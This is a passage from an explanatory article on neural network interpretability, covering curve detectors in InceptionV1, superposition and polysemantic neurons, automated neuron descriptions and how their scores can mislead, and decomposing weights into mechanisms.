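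The sixth kind of evidence is how later neurons use the curve detectors. The next layer uses them to build detectors of circles, spirals and three-dimensional curved surfaces, all of which involve curves. This makes it less likely that the curve detectors respond to something that only happens to accompany curves in photographs, though it doesn't show that every later neuron uses them this way.

The curve neurons fire slightly more when short lines stick out at right angles to the curve, which the researchers called "combing". They also found combing in networks trained on other images, so it isn't specific to InceptionV1. They considered several explanations, none clearly better than the others. The lines might matter because wheels have spokes and clocks have marks around the rim, because the detectors also help to detect fur, or because the lines make the curve stand out more from its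 surroundings. Combing could also have no use and be a side effect of a convenient way to build the detector.

### Rebuilding the detectors by hand

For the last and most demanding kind of evidence, Olah set the weights of a small network by hand, working from his understanding of the algorithm rather than copying the originals. The first neurons detect edges at particular orientations. Later ones combine edges into lines, and lines into small curves, and the final ones combine lines and small curves into full curves. At each stage, a neuron gets positive weights along the shape it is meant to detect. The circuit has around 50,000 parameters, but few had to be worked out separately because so many are rotated versions of one another.

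In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested the handmade neurons on drawn curves and found that they approximated the originals across a range of radii and orientations. This shows that the group's account of the algorithm is enough to produce a working curve detector, which no collection of example images could show.

Drawn curves are an easy test, however, because they have plain backgrounds and simple colours. Unlike the originals, the copy wasn't robust to changes in colour and texture. So it reproduces the shape part of the account but lacks much of the generality that the researchers claimed for the real neurons.

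It's also unclear how well the copy works inside InceptionV1. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, in *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in image models, writes that the group inserted the handmade neurons and "(mostly)" recovered the network's original performance, but he gives no figure. Christiano, as described above, discussed an experiment that recovered half of the lost accuracy, which is less than "mostly" suggests. Nanda lists as open problems how much performance a handmade version can recover and whether someone could build one that handles colour.

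Even a perfect score wouldn't settle purity, since leaving out a rare second function would hardly affect it.

### The missing curve detectors

All seven kinds of evidence start from a neuron that someone has already chosen. So they can show a great deal about 3b:379, but they can't show whether mixed3b has other curve detectors besides the ten.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, returned to the layer with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as sums of learned components, called latents. She trained it on activations from the network's training images, using only the group of neurons in mixed3b where the curve detectors are concentrated, and gave it eight times as many latents as the group has neurons. To study the same network as the original researchers, she first corrected small errors in a widely used copy of InceptionV1. These errors were in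 one type of layer and changed the network's behaviour significantly.

She then tested the learned features on drawn curves, as the earlier group had done with neurons. Some features closely matched the known curve neurons. Others responded to curves at several of the orientations that no single neuron covered. The layer had already carried information about these curves, spread over combinations of neurons.

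The double curve detectors were an obvious place to look for such combinations. Gorton found that one of them split mainly into three features: a detector for each of the two orientations, and another double curve detector. She suspected that the double feature was a failure of the autoencoder. To check, she trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on activity, which pushes them to use fewer components at a time. The double feature's maximum activation fell, and the single-curve features' maximums rose. This fits her suspicion but doesn't prove that the network has two separate curve features here, because the penalty itself changes which features an autoencoder learns.

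Gorton calls her work a "very early report" and presents examples rather than a systematic survey. Her new curve features have been studied much less closely than 3b:379. She examined them using feature visualisation, photographs from across their activation range and drawn curves. She didn't trace the weights that produce the features, look at what later neurons do with them or rebuild any by hand.

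Her results leave the account of 3b:379 intact, since some of the learned features closely resemble the known neurons, but the claim about the family has to change. The layer may well cover more or less every orientation, but the ten neurons don't do it alone, and no amount of further work on any of them would have revealed the missing detectors. The earlier researchers had seen the gaps in their plots but had no way to look for curve detectors that weren't neurons.

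A sparse autoencoder is one such way, but it does not guarantee that the new list is complete. Orientation is continuous, so there may be no correct number of curve detectors to find. An autoencoder with more latents might divide the same range more finely.

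## Why do many neurons have no single meaning?

The curve neurons are unusual in that each has a single meaning. Neuron 4e:55, in mixed4e, a later layer of InceptionV1, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. For years it was the field's standard example of a polysemantic neuron.

Olah and colleagues considered whether neuron 4e:55 might respond to something that cats and cars share. They rejected the idea because feature visualisation produced eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a common element.

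One circuit suggested to Olah and colleagues why a network might mix unrelated things. The car detector that looks for windows above wheels is in layer mixed4c. The next layer could have had its own car detector, but instead the network spread the car neuron's output over several neurons that mostly seemed to detect dogs. So the network had already separated cars from other things, and then mixed them up again. The researchers guessed that this saves neurons for more important tasks and does little harm as long as cars and dogs don't appear together.

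A simple example shows how a later layer could separate mixed meanings. Suppose neuron P responds to poodles and cars, and neuron Q responds to beagles and cars, each with an activation of 1. A later neuron that computes ReLU(P + Q − 1) gives 1 for a car and 0 for a lone poodle or beagle, so it detects cars, which neither P nor Q can do alone. It also wrongly gives 1 for a photograph of a poodle beside a beagle, but this mistake is rare.

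Mixing makes the weights much harder to interpret. If one neuron has five meanings and connects to another neuron with five meanings, a single weight connects 25 pairs of meanings. Perhaps the weight is 2 because the first neuron's "wheel" should excite the second neuron's "car". The same weight also links the other 24 pairs. Some of these links may matter, and weights from other neurons may cancel the rest. To tell which links matter, a researcher has to study those other neurons too, and they may be just as mixed. With one neuron per meaning, there would be 25 separate weights, and most of them could be zero.

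### The superposition hypothesis

Olah and colleagues called the storage of features across shared neurons superposition. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic studied it in a toy model small enough to understand completely. The model compresses a list of n feature strengths, x, into a shorter list of m numbers, h, and then tries to recover the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a grid of weights, Wᵀ is the same grid with rows and columns swapped, and b is a list of biases. Training adjusts W and b to make the output x′ as close as possible to x, with a larger penalty for errors on features the experimenters marked as important. Each column of W is the direction in which the model stores one feature. Because the experimenters chose the features, they have a list of the true ones to check against, which nobody has for a real network.

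Take three features and two hidden numbers, with all biases zero. One good arrangement stores the features along three arrows 120 degrees apart:

- feature 1: (1, 0)
- feature 2: (−0.5, 0.87)
- feature 3: (−0.5, −0.87)

The model reads a feature back by multiplying h by that feature's arrow, coordinate by coordinate, adding the two products and applying ReLU. If only feature 1 is active, h is (1, 0). The sums for the three features are then 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU sets the two negative ones to zero.

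| Active features | h | Sums before ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

One active feature comes back exactly. Two come back at half strength, and three cancel out completely.

The first of the two hidden coordinates is 1 for feature 1 and −0.5 for features 2 and 3. The second is 0 for feature 1, 0.87 for feature 2 and −0.87 for feature 3. Neither coordinate stands for a single feature, even though every feature has a definite direction. Someone who studied the coordinates one at a time would find two polysemantic units and might conclude that the model was disorganized.

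How well this arrangement works depends on how often features are active together. Suppose each feature is active 1 per cent of the time, independently and always at strength 1. If the model gave two features a coordinate each and dropped the third, its average squared error would be 0.01. With the three arrows, it would be only about 0.00015. If each feature were active half the time, the arrows would do slightly worse, with an error of 0.56 compared with 0.50 for dropping one feature.

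Elhage and colleagues found the same dependence in models they trained to store five features in two hidden numbers. When the features were always active, the model kept the two most important and ignored the rest. When features were active less often, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. When they were active even less often, it stored all five, as arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

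Larger layers have far more room for this. A layer of n neurons has only n directions at right angles to one another, but Olah and colleagues point out that the number of directions almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. Real features may also be rare enough for this to work, since most photographs, for example, contain no cars. The toy model can't show that a real network has too few neurons for its features, or that training produces this sort of solution in one.

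### Are neurons special directions at all?

The toy model's two coordinates are as arbitrary as those of the residual stream. Rotating all three arrows by the same angle would leave every output unchanged, so there is no reason to expect either coordinate to mean something.

Rotation matters for neurons, which form a privileged basis. Take two neurons whose weighted sums are 1 and −1. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the point by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating it back gives (1, −1). The results differ, so adjusting the neighbouring weights cannot, in general, cancel the rotation's effect.

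But a privileged basis doesn't guarantee that each neuron has one meaning, even when there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own. Suppose two neurons store two features, which lie along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). After ReLU, the first feature gives (0.71, 0.71) and the second gives (0.71, 0). The first neuron responds equally to both features, but a later layer can still tell them apart by looking at the second neuron. This fails only when both features are active, because the output is then (1.41, 0), the same as the second feature alone at twice the strength.

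So the nonlinearity penalises some ways of sharing neurons, and the penalty depends on how often the features occur together. If they almost never do, training puts little pressure on the network to give each its own neuron. Gorton's missing curve detectors show that features can lie between neurons even in a layer where many neurons are easy to interpret. They are a mild case, because a curve halfway between two neurons' preferred orientations partly excites both, and each neuron is still responding to a curve close to the one it prefers.

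### Sharing by accident

The example with two neurons also shows that polysemanticity is different from superposition, which is one possible explanation for the polysemanticity researchers observe. Lecomte and colleagues (2023) offered another explanation, that unrelated features can end up on the same neuron by accident even when there are plenty of neurons for all of them.

Another model is much like the one above, but it has at least as many neurons as features, and a penalty on activity pushes each feature to concentrate on a single neuron. Before training, every feature has small random weights to all the neurons. During training, each feature tends to concentrate on the neuron to which it had the largest starting weight, while its other weights shrink. Sometimes two features have their largest starting weight to the same neuron.

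If two features push the same neuron in the same direction, they interfere with each other, and training tends to separate them. If they push it in opposite directions, the final ReLU removes the interference, so they can keep sharing the neuron.

Two features share a neuron more often than one might guess, for the same reason that two people in a small group often share a birthday. With 100 features and 1,000 neurons, there are 4,950 pairs of features, and each pair has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being most strongly tied to the same neuron. On average, about five pairs share a neuron, even though nine-tenths of the neurons are unused.

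Lecomte and colleagues presented their explanation as an addition to superposition. Results from a small model can't establish how much accidental sharing a large network contains. The two explanations suggest different remedies. If features share neurons because there are too few neurons, the network needs more neurons or fewer features. If the sharing is an accident at the start of training, a different way of training might prevent it without reducing performance.

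### Misleading appearances

Before explaining why neurons have several meanings, researchers have to count the meanings correctly, and they can go wrong in both directions.

Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) found neurons that seemed to have one meaning but didn't. They studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and looked at the sentences that activated a given neuron most strongly. Within one collection of texts, these sentences often had an obvious theme. In another collection, the sentences that most activated the same neuron often had a different and equally obvious theme. The researchers called this an interpretability illusion, since anyone who used only one collection would have concluded that the neuron had a single meaning.

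Geometry partly explains this. BERT represents sentences as points, with similar sentences close together, and each collection of texts fills only some of the space. The sentences that score highest along any direction lie at the edge of their collection's region, often near one another, so they tend to have something in common whether or not the direction means anything. Combinations of neurons produced the same illusion. It may have been easier to find in BERT because the "neurons" here were coordinates of the model's output, where no activation function acts on each coordinate separately. Still, checking several collections of texts is worthwhile for any unit.

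The opposite mistake is to see two meanings where there is one. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, give the example of a neuron that activates for both "lender" and "riverside". Standard measures would count this as superposition, but English uses the word "bank" for both, and a neuron that only detects that word's spelling has one meaning. Ait Hou and Hwa therefore set out to measure how much of the apparent overlap comes from shared words.

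### How common are polysemantic neurons now?

Until recently, published studies found few interpretable neurons in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) scored the neurons of a one-layer transformer for interpretability out of 14. The median neuron scored 0 because the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. In the same year, an OpenAI project that used one language model to describe another's neurons could interpret about 1.7 per cent of them, even on its most generous measure.

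Nick Cammarata, who started that project and had labelled the curve patches by hand, has changed his mind about the cause. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), an essay he published in October at the AI start-up Goodfire, he argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1 and is probably unimportant elsewhere. He presents this as a working hypothesis.

He now thinks that 4e:55 detects a V shape, which a cat's pointed face and the front of a car both have. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that the neuron also fires for foxes' faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These cases are useful because "cats and cars" would not have predicted them. It is less obvious how a V shape explains the neuron's response to furry legs. The V shape doesn't make the older description false. According to Head Topics'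 *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the essay was revised on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V as their common feature. Drawn Vs without fur or headlights would be a good test of how strongly the neuron responds to the shape alone, as drawn curves were for 3b:379.

Cammarata, who found the car circuit with Olah in 2019, now says that no later neuron combines the dog neurons' outputs to recover the car. In the toy version above, this would mean that P and Q exist but the neuron computing P + Q − 1 doesn't. Without that neuron, there is no evidence that the network was storing cars for later use. Cammarata never saw another circuit of this kind and knows of no published example.

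Cammarata's retraining of InceptionV1 gives more direct evidence about the cause. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were interpretable. He trained a version of the same size on the same data, adding architectural improvements that later researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer of the new version are easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had forced unrelated concepts together, the new version should have had the same problem. He also trained networks across a 300-fold range of sizes, and found that smaller ones had neurons for broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than a greater number of arbitrary mixtures. This is strong evidence against superposition as the main cause in that network, provided that other researchers judge the neurons similarly.

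His account replaces superposition with "recursive generalization", in which a neuron learns during training to detect things related to what it already detects, and then things related to those. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi quotes him describing another neuron that fired mostly on "pr" but also on seemingly random strings in web addresses. When decoded, those strings turned out to contain "pr" words.

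Cammarata's evidence for language models is an audit of Qwen3-32B that he calls preliminary. It counts "poles" instead of neurons, where a pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. About 90 per cent of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood. A neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated job when negative would count as two poles with one job each, although the neuron has two meanings.

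The rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent is not a like-for-like comparison, as thezvi points out. The models, methods and standards all differ. A second comparison uses the same model. The 2023 project studied GPT-2 XL, which has 307,200 neurons, and Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata, using newer AI tools, now finds one main meaning for about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500. Sampling error is about 4 percentage points either way, too small to explain the increase. Better tools and a looser standard could both have contributed, but these figures don't show how much each did.

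Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks the standard is too loose, and several of the examples still look polysemantic to him, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. Chris Potts of Stanford University was harsher and considers the essay little more than a hunch, according to the account of MIT Technology Review's reporting in *Media Monitor* (2026).

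Much of the dispute is about what counts as "unrelated". Each step from "iy" to "do it yourself" is short, but someone who knew only that the neuron detects "iy" would be surprised when it fired for the whole phrase. Enough short steps could connect almost any two things. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one thing and on how far down the range of activations one looks. He thinks the reason the meanings share a neuron matters more, and he has a point. A researcher who knows that extra meanings grow out of the main one has some idea of where to look for them, which the main meaning wouldn't provide if superposition had put them together.

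Other researchers continue to build on superposition. *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) uses it to connect neuroscience with AI interpretability, and Barez and colleagues list it among the field's core hypotheses. Cammarata's case against superposition is much stronger for InceptionV1 than for large language models. He changed InceptionV1's architecture and saw the mixtures disappear, but in language models he measured only how neurons look, which doesn't show the cause.

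Even a model full of single-meaning neurons could keep some information in combinations of them. Cammarata accepts that the importance of combinations is an open question, *Media Monitor* reports. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe a language model's computation as sparsely as the components that sparse autoencoders learn, so researchers may not need huge combinations of neurons to trace a piece of behaviour. But a circuit with few neurons can still contain polysemantic ones. The car detector made of P and Q has only two neurons, and both also respond to dogs.

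## How accurate are written descriptions of neurons?

A group of researchers spent months studying the ten curve neurons, a pace too slow to cover all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4, then the company's best model, to describe every one of these 307,200 neurons, and published the descriptions.

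### Writing a description and scoring it

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the network on a large collection of text and keep the excerpts on which the neuron's activation is highest.
2. Show these excerpts and their activations to a language model, the explainer, and ask it for a short description of what the neuron responds to.
3. Give the description and some text to another model, the simulator. Without seeing the real activations, the simulator predicts one for each token, from 0 to 10.
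4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and real activations. It is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

Suppose the description is "days of the week" and the text is "See you on Wednesday". The simulator predicts activations of 0, 0, 0 and 10 for the four words, and the real activations are 0, 0, 0 and 8. The correlation is 1 because the predictions are proportional to the real activations. If the text also includes "We met on Thursday", and the simulator again predicts 0, 0, 0 and 10 but the neuron doesn't fire on any of those words, the correlation over all eight words falls to 0.65.

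In early work, OpenAI reported that GPT-4's descriptions scored at least 0.8 for over 1,000 neurons but scored badly for the vast majority. Most of the well-described neurons were "not very interesting", and GPT-4 failed to describe many of the interesting ones accurately. People wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did. The method also worked less well on larger models.

Bills and colleagues also tested directions, starting with random ones in layer 10. They had the model describe each direction, adjusted the direction's coefficients to fit the description better, and repeated both steps. According to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, these directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. This suggests that neurons aren't the easiest directions to describe, though the comparison favours the adjusted directions because the procedure changed them to raise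 this score.

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at the research lab Transluce improved the procedure and applied it to all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta. Activations in this model can be negative, so they generated two descriptions for each neuron, one for its most positive activations and one for its most negative.

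The main improvement was to write many candidate descriptions and keep the one with the highest score. For one neuron, a description about technical terms scored 0.04, one about stability and reliability scored 0.08, and a list of word fragments containing "ab", such as "stab" and "LAB", scored 0.86. For the full set, the explainer wrote 25 candidates for each neuron. The highest-scoring candidates averaged 0.61, while descriptions by people averaged 0.55 on the neurons the group annotated by hand. Part of this advantage may come from selecting the best of many candidates. At about 4.6 cents per neuron, describing the whole model would cost about $21,000.

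### Checking descriptions for errors

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues checked 300 of the GPT-2 XL descriptions for two kinds of error. All 300 had scored at least 0.8, which put them in the top 0.6 per cent.

Researchers tested whether neurons fire when their descriptions fit. They had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each description and put them into sentences. On average, 64 per cent of these made the neuron fire. The researchers also tested whether the descriptions cover everything that makes the neurons fire. They collected cases of each neuron firing from a large body of text and had GPT-3.5 compare them with the description. The descriptions covered only half of these cases.

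A neuron described as "days of the week" fired for "Wednesday" in one test sentence but not for "Thursday" in another. Another, described as "four-digit years", fired for 1959 but not for 2003. The group checked the test sentences by hand and removed the ambiguous ones, so bad sentences probably don't explain much of the failure. However, the test is strict in that it counts any activation above zero as firing, whereas GPT-4 wrote its descriptions from the strongest activations.

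Huang and colleagues argue that descriptions could score so highly and still be wrong so often because of the text used to score them. OpenAI's score used ten excerpts per neuron, five with its highest activations and five chosen at random. A neuron might fire only for "2000" but have the description "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the description is wrong, but this can lower the score only if "2001" appears in one of the random excerpts. If 1 per cent of excerpts contain "2001", the chance of that is about 5 per cent.

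Some descriptions are also too vague to check. More than 30 per cent of OpenAI's descriptions contain the words "related to". "Mentions of pizza and related food items" could include mozzarella, lasagne or both. "Sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" leaves it unclear whether a question mark should make the neuron fire. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be better than English for describing neurons.

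### Checking for a causal effect

Huang and colleagues also copied activations from one input to another to test whether the neurons affect the output. For example, the model processes "The year after 2023 is" with a neuron's activation replaced by its value from "The year after 2000 is". If that neuron encodes the year, the model should now output 2001.

They ran similar tests for numbers, verbs, places and expressions of time, replacing the activations of many neurons at once. For most tasks, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 descriptions had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Numbers were the exception, but even there the descriptions did much worse than a simpler method, which chose neurons whose activations were high on the relevant words and low on others. In the first layer, the top 20 per cent of neurons ranked by this method accounted for 80 per cent of the effect.

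Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing one neuron changed the model's answer, and the smallest effective groups had hundreds of neurons. This is a problem for anyone who wants to edit a model by searching its neuron descriptions. It is weaker evidence that the individual descriptions are false, because a neuron that carries a small share of the information about years, for example, would fail this test when changed alone, even if its description were perfect.

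### Scores that hide a wrong description

The problem with "2000 and 2001" is general. Oikarinen and colleagues, who used the pet neuron example, point out that nearly every score compares the neuron's activation on each input with a judgment of whether the description fits that input. The judgments come from human raters, existing labels or a model. The researchers put the scoring methods of 19 studies into this form, which let them test the formulas on their own.

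Two sanity checks test the scores used to rate descriptions. The missing labels test starts with a correct description and randomly removes half of the inputs it fits, as if the description were too narrow. The extra labels test randomly adds inputs until the description fits twice as many, as if it were too broad. Both changes make the description worse, so any usable score should fall.

Many scores don't clearly distinguish a correct description of a neuron from one that is too broad or too narrow. For example, a neuron might fire on 10 of 10,000 inputs, always with the same strength. The correct description fits exactly those 10 inputs. A description that is too broad might fit them and 10 others, and one that is too narrow might fit only 5 of them.

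| Score | Correct | Too broad | Too narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: how often neuron and description agree | 1 | 0.999 | 0.9995 |
| Recall: share of firings that the description fits | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Precision: share of fitting inputs that make the neuron fire | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| AUC: chance that the description ranks a firing input above a non-firing one (ties count half) | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.75 |
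| F1: harmonic mean of precision and recall | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| IoU: inputs in both sets, divided by inputs in either | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The neuron doesn't activate on half of the inputs that the broad description fits, yet accuracy falls by only 0.001. This is because nearly all inputs neither activate the neuron nor fit the description, and these count as agreement. A description that fitted no inputs would still have an accuracy of 0.999. AUC barely reflects the error for the same reason. If the neuron fired on half of the inputs, the mistake would lower both scores noticeably, but units that fire rarely are common, and sparse autoencoders are designed to produce them.

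Recall never penalises a description for being too broad. This matters because researchers measure recall when they show people the images that activate a neuron most strongly and ask whether a label fits, which Oikarinen and colleagues think may be the most common check. Precision has the opposite fault of never penalising a description for being too narrow.

Of the 18 scores tested, only five clearly passed: correlation, F1, IoU, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. Passing is a minimum requirement. For example, adding 1 to all of a neuron's activations makes cosine similarity nearly useless, even though the next layer's biases could cancel the change.

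Correlation passes the extra labels test only on a fair sample of inputs. OpenAI and Transluce both scored descriptions by correlation, but half of OpenAI's excerpts and 20 of Transluce's 25 came from the neuron's strongest activations. In the example above, a sample of the 10 firings and 10 random inputs would include none of the broad description's mistakes about 99 per cent of the time, and the correlation would then be a perfect 1. On real neurons, the correlation fell in the extra labels test more than 99 per cent of the time with a fair sample, but only 60 per cent of the time when half the sample came from the strongest activations.

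The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a unit that fires for "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". If the description mentions only "stop", the simulator will predict activity for every "stop" and still get a high correlation, because the excerpts that activate the unit most strongly contain few other uses of "stop".

Oikarinen and colleagues also compared the scores on neurons with known functions, mostly final-layer neurons that each represent a class such as a dog breed. They measured how reliably each score ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones, with 1 as the maximum. Correlation on a fair sample did best, at 0.88. Correlation on a sample biased toward strong activations got 0.66, slightly below recall. Neurons in earlier layers may behave differently, but it is hard to see why the biased sample would work better there.

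Researchers oversample strong activations because it saves money. Most random inputs don't activate the neuron, so a fair sample needs many more labels. They can correct for the oversampling by weighting each input according to how common inputs of its kind are.

### A neuron as a weighted sum of concepts

A better score would expose bad descriptions, but it wouldn't help if no short phrase fits the neuron. Oikarinen and Weng's *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) replaces the single label with a list of concepts and a weight for each. The neuron that responds strongly to snow and weakly to dogs might get

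activation ≈ 3 × snow + 1 × dog

where "snow" and "dog" are the probabilities that the image contains each. An image that certainly contains a dog and no snow should then produce 1. The label "snow" predicts 0 for it, and "snow or dog" wrongly predicts the same activation as for snow.

Oikarinen and Weng found that a neuron's highest activations account for only a small part of its causal effect, so the weaker terms in a weighted sum of concepts are worth including. These sums predicted activations better than single labels did on images the method had not used. But they can't express every combination of concepts. If a neuron fired only for dogs in snow, a sum would wrongly predict some activity for a dog on a beach.

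### Several descriptions per neuron

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gives a neuron a separate description for each of its meanings. A language model first writes a deliberately broad account of the excerpts that activate the neuron most strongly. The system splits this account into single conditions, groups the similar ones, and treats each group as one meaning. It then rewrites each group's description about five times, using the correlation with the neuron's real activations as feedback.

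In the layers it examined, the system found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.2 to 2.5 in two smaller models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Rewriting the descriptions using feedback raised their scores in all 12 layers by about 0.05 to 0.10, to between 0.39 and 0.66, which shows that the feedback helps. The comparison doesn't test whether several descriptions are better than one, because both versions split the neuron in the same way.

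The number of meanings also depends on how finely the system groups the conditions. It might count a related offshoot, of the sort Cammarata found in Qwen3-32B, as a separate meaning. So we can't tell from these averages how common unrelated meanings are, or whether superposition causes them.

### Reading the weights as words

Both of these methods depend on a collection of inputs, which might not show everything a neuron does. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, look for a neuron's meanings in its weights instead. Their method, ROTATE, relies on the fact that a neuron has as many output weights as the residual stream has dimensions. The model's final step converts the residual stream into a number for every token in its vocabulary, so applying that step directly to the neuron's output weights shows which tokens the neuron makes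 more or less likely. One can treat its input weights in the same way.

A neuron with several meanings gives a jumble of tokens. Avrahamy and colleagues therefore look for nearby directions whose tokens are less mixed. They use kurtosis to measure how mixed the tokens are. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of each number's distance from the mean, in standard deviations, and it is high when a few numbers are far from the rest. A list of 99 zeros and a single 1 has a kurtosis of about 98, compared with 3 for a bell curve. Neurons that earlier researchers had linked to a single concept tended to have high kurtosis. In Llama-2-7B, the median such neuron had higher kurtosis than 90 per cent of random neurons from the same layers.

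Starting from the neuron's weights w, the method searches for a rotated version v that minimises

−λ log(1 + kurtosis of v's token numbers) + (1 − cosine similarity of v and w)

The first term rewards a sharp set of tokens, the second keeps v close to the original neuron, and λ sets the balance between them. The method then hides the tokens that stood out most and searches again, 50 times for each set of weights. Avrahamy and colleagues call the resulting directions vocabulary channels. The method finds these channels without running the model on any text. The descriptions did rely on running it, because the language model that wrote them was given the text that activated each channel most strongly, along with the channel's top tokens.

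The group tested 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each channel, a language model wrote 40 texts that matched the description and 40 that didn't. The matching texts excited the neuron significantly more than the others for 46 to 71 per cent of channels, depending on the layer. The same test succeeded for 33 to 49 per cent of components from sparse autoencoders. These rates are much better than chance, but many channel descriptions failed a fairly easy test, which only required the matching texts to produce a higher average.

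Removing a channel from the neuron's input weights nearly eliminated the neuron's response to the inputs assigned to that channel and barely changed its response to other inputs. The loss of response follows partly from the method, because the researchers assigned each input to the channel it matched most closely. The small effect on other inputs is more informative, because it suggests that the channels are fairly separate.

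Avrahamy and colleagues also merged the channel descriptions into one description for each end of a neuron's range and compared these with Transluce's. An AI judge read a text that excited the neuron and chose the description that explained it better. For texts ranked 100th to 500th by activation, ROTATE's descriptions won 63 to 69 per cent of the comparisons. This fits the complaint that descriptions based on the strongest activations miss weaker ones, although texts with these ranks still excite the neuron strongly. The judge only chose the better of two descriptions, so both could be wrong.

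### What a perfect score leaves out

A description that perfectly predicted a neuron's activation on a fair sample of text would cover the neuron's whole range of responses, at least for that kind of text, which is the first of the five requirements for a full account. It still wouldn't explain how the weights produce those responses. OpenAI warned that even its high-scoring descriptions might fail on unfamiliar text because they only describe a correlation. ROTATE uses the weights, but it translates them into words rather than tracing them back to earlier neurons.

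The description also wouldn't cover what the neuron does to the rest of the network. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that fires on full stops might make the next word more likely to start with a capital letter, or help the model count sentences. Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge that their framework covers only the input side, and think an ideal account might need a separate description of the neuron's effects.

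Even a description with a nearly perfect score can miss a rare function. The neuron described earlier fires for A on 1 input in 10 and for C on 1 in 100,000. If it fires equally strongly for both, the description "A" has a correlation of 0.9999 with the neuron's activations, even when measured over every possible input. Adding C would raise the score by less than 0.0001, so the scores would hardly ever give grounds for choosing the complete description.

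## Could the basic units be pieces of the weights?

Activations and learned features are results of a network's computation. A researcher who knows that a feature stands for river banks knows what the network has computed at that point, but not how the weights produced that result. Some researchers therefore look for the basic units in the weights.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) argued in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* that a network's basic units could be pieces of its weights. Training changes a network's parameters, so they think it natural to look there for what the network has learned. They call these pieces mechanisms and describe them as steps in the network's algorithm rather than representations of the input. Suppose a network stores the fact that the sky is blue. The weights involved might belong to many neurons in several layers, but Braun and colleagues contend that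 those weights form one mechanism. Removing it should change the output only when the network uses that fact.

On this view, mechanisms are the basic units, and a feature is whatever property of the input activates one. This would narrow the loosest definition of a feature, which counts any function of the input, even "cat or car". That combination would be a feature only if the network had a mechanism dedicated to it.

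The argument relies on the assumptions that a trained network has separate mechanisms and that the weights of these mechanisms add up to the network's weights. The second doesn't follow from the first, because a network could have two separable abilities without its weights being the sum of a separate set for each ability.

### One matrix in two pieces

Take two neurons with the same two inputs, x₁ and x₂. Their weighted sums are 3x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 3x₂. One can write this small weight matrix, W, as the sum of two pieces, A and B:

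| | Weights of neuron 1 | Weights of neuron 2 | Sums for input (1, 1) | Sums for input (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 3, 1 | 1, 3 | 4, 4 | 2, −2 |
| A | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |
| B | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, −2 |

Both pieces are rank-one matrices, so each computes a single number from the input and adds multiples of it to the neurons' sums. A computes x₁ + x₂ and adds twice that to both sums. B computes x₁ − x₂, adds it to neuron 1's sum and subtracts it from neuron 2's. The number a piece computes serves as its activation, so a rank-one piece is a unit in the sense used so far.

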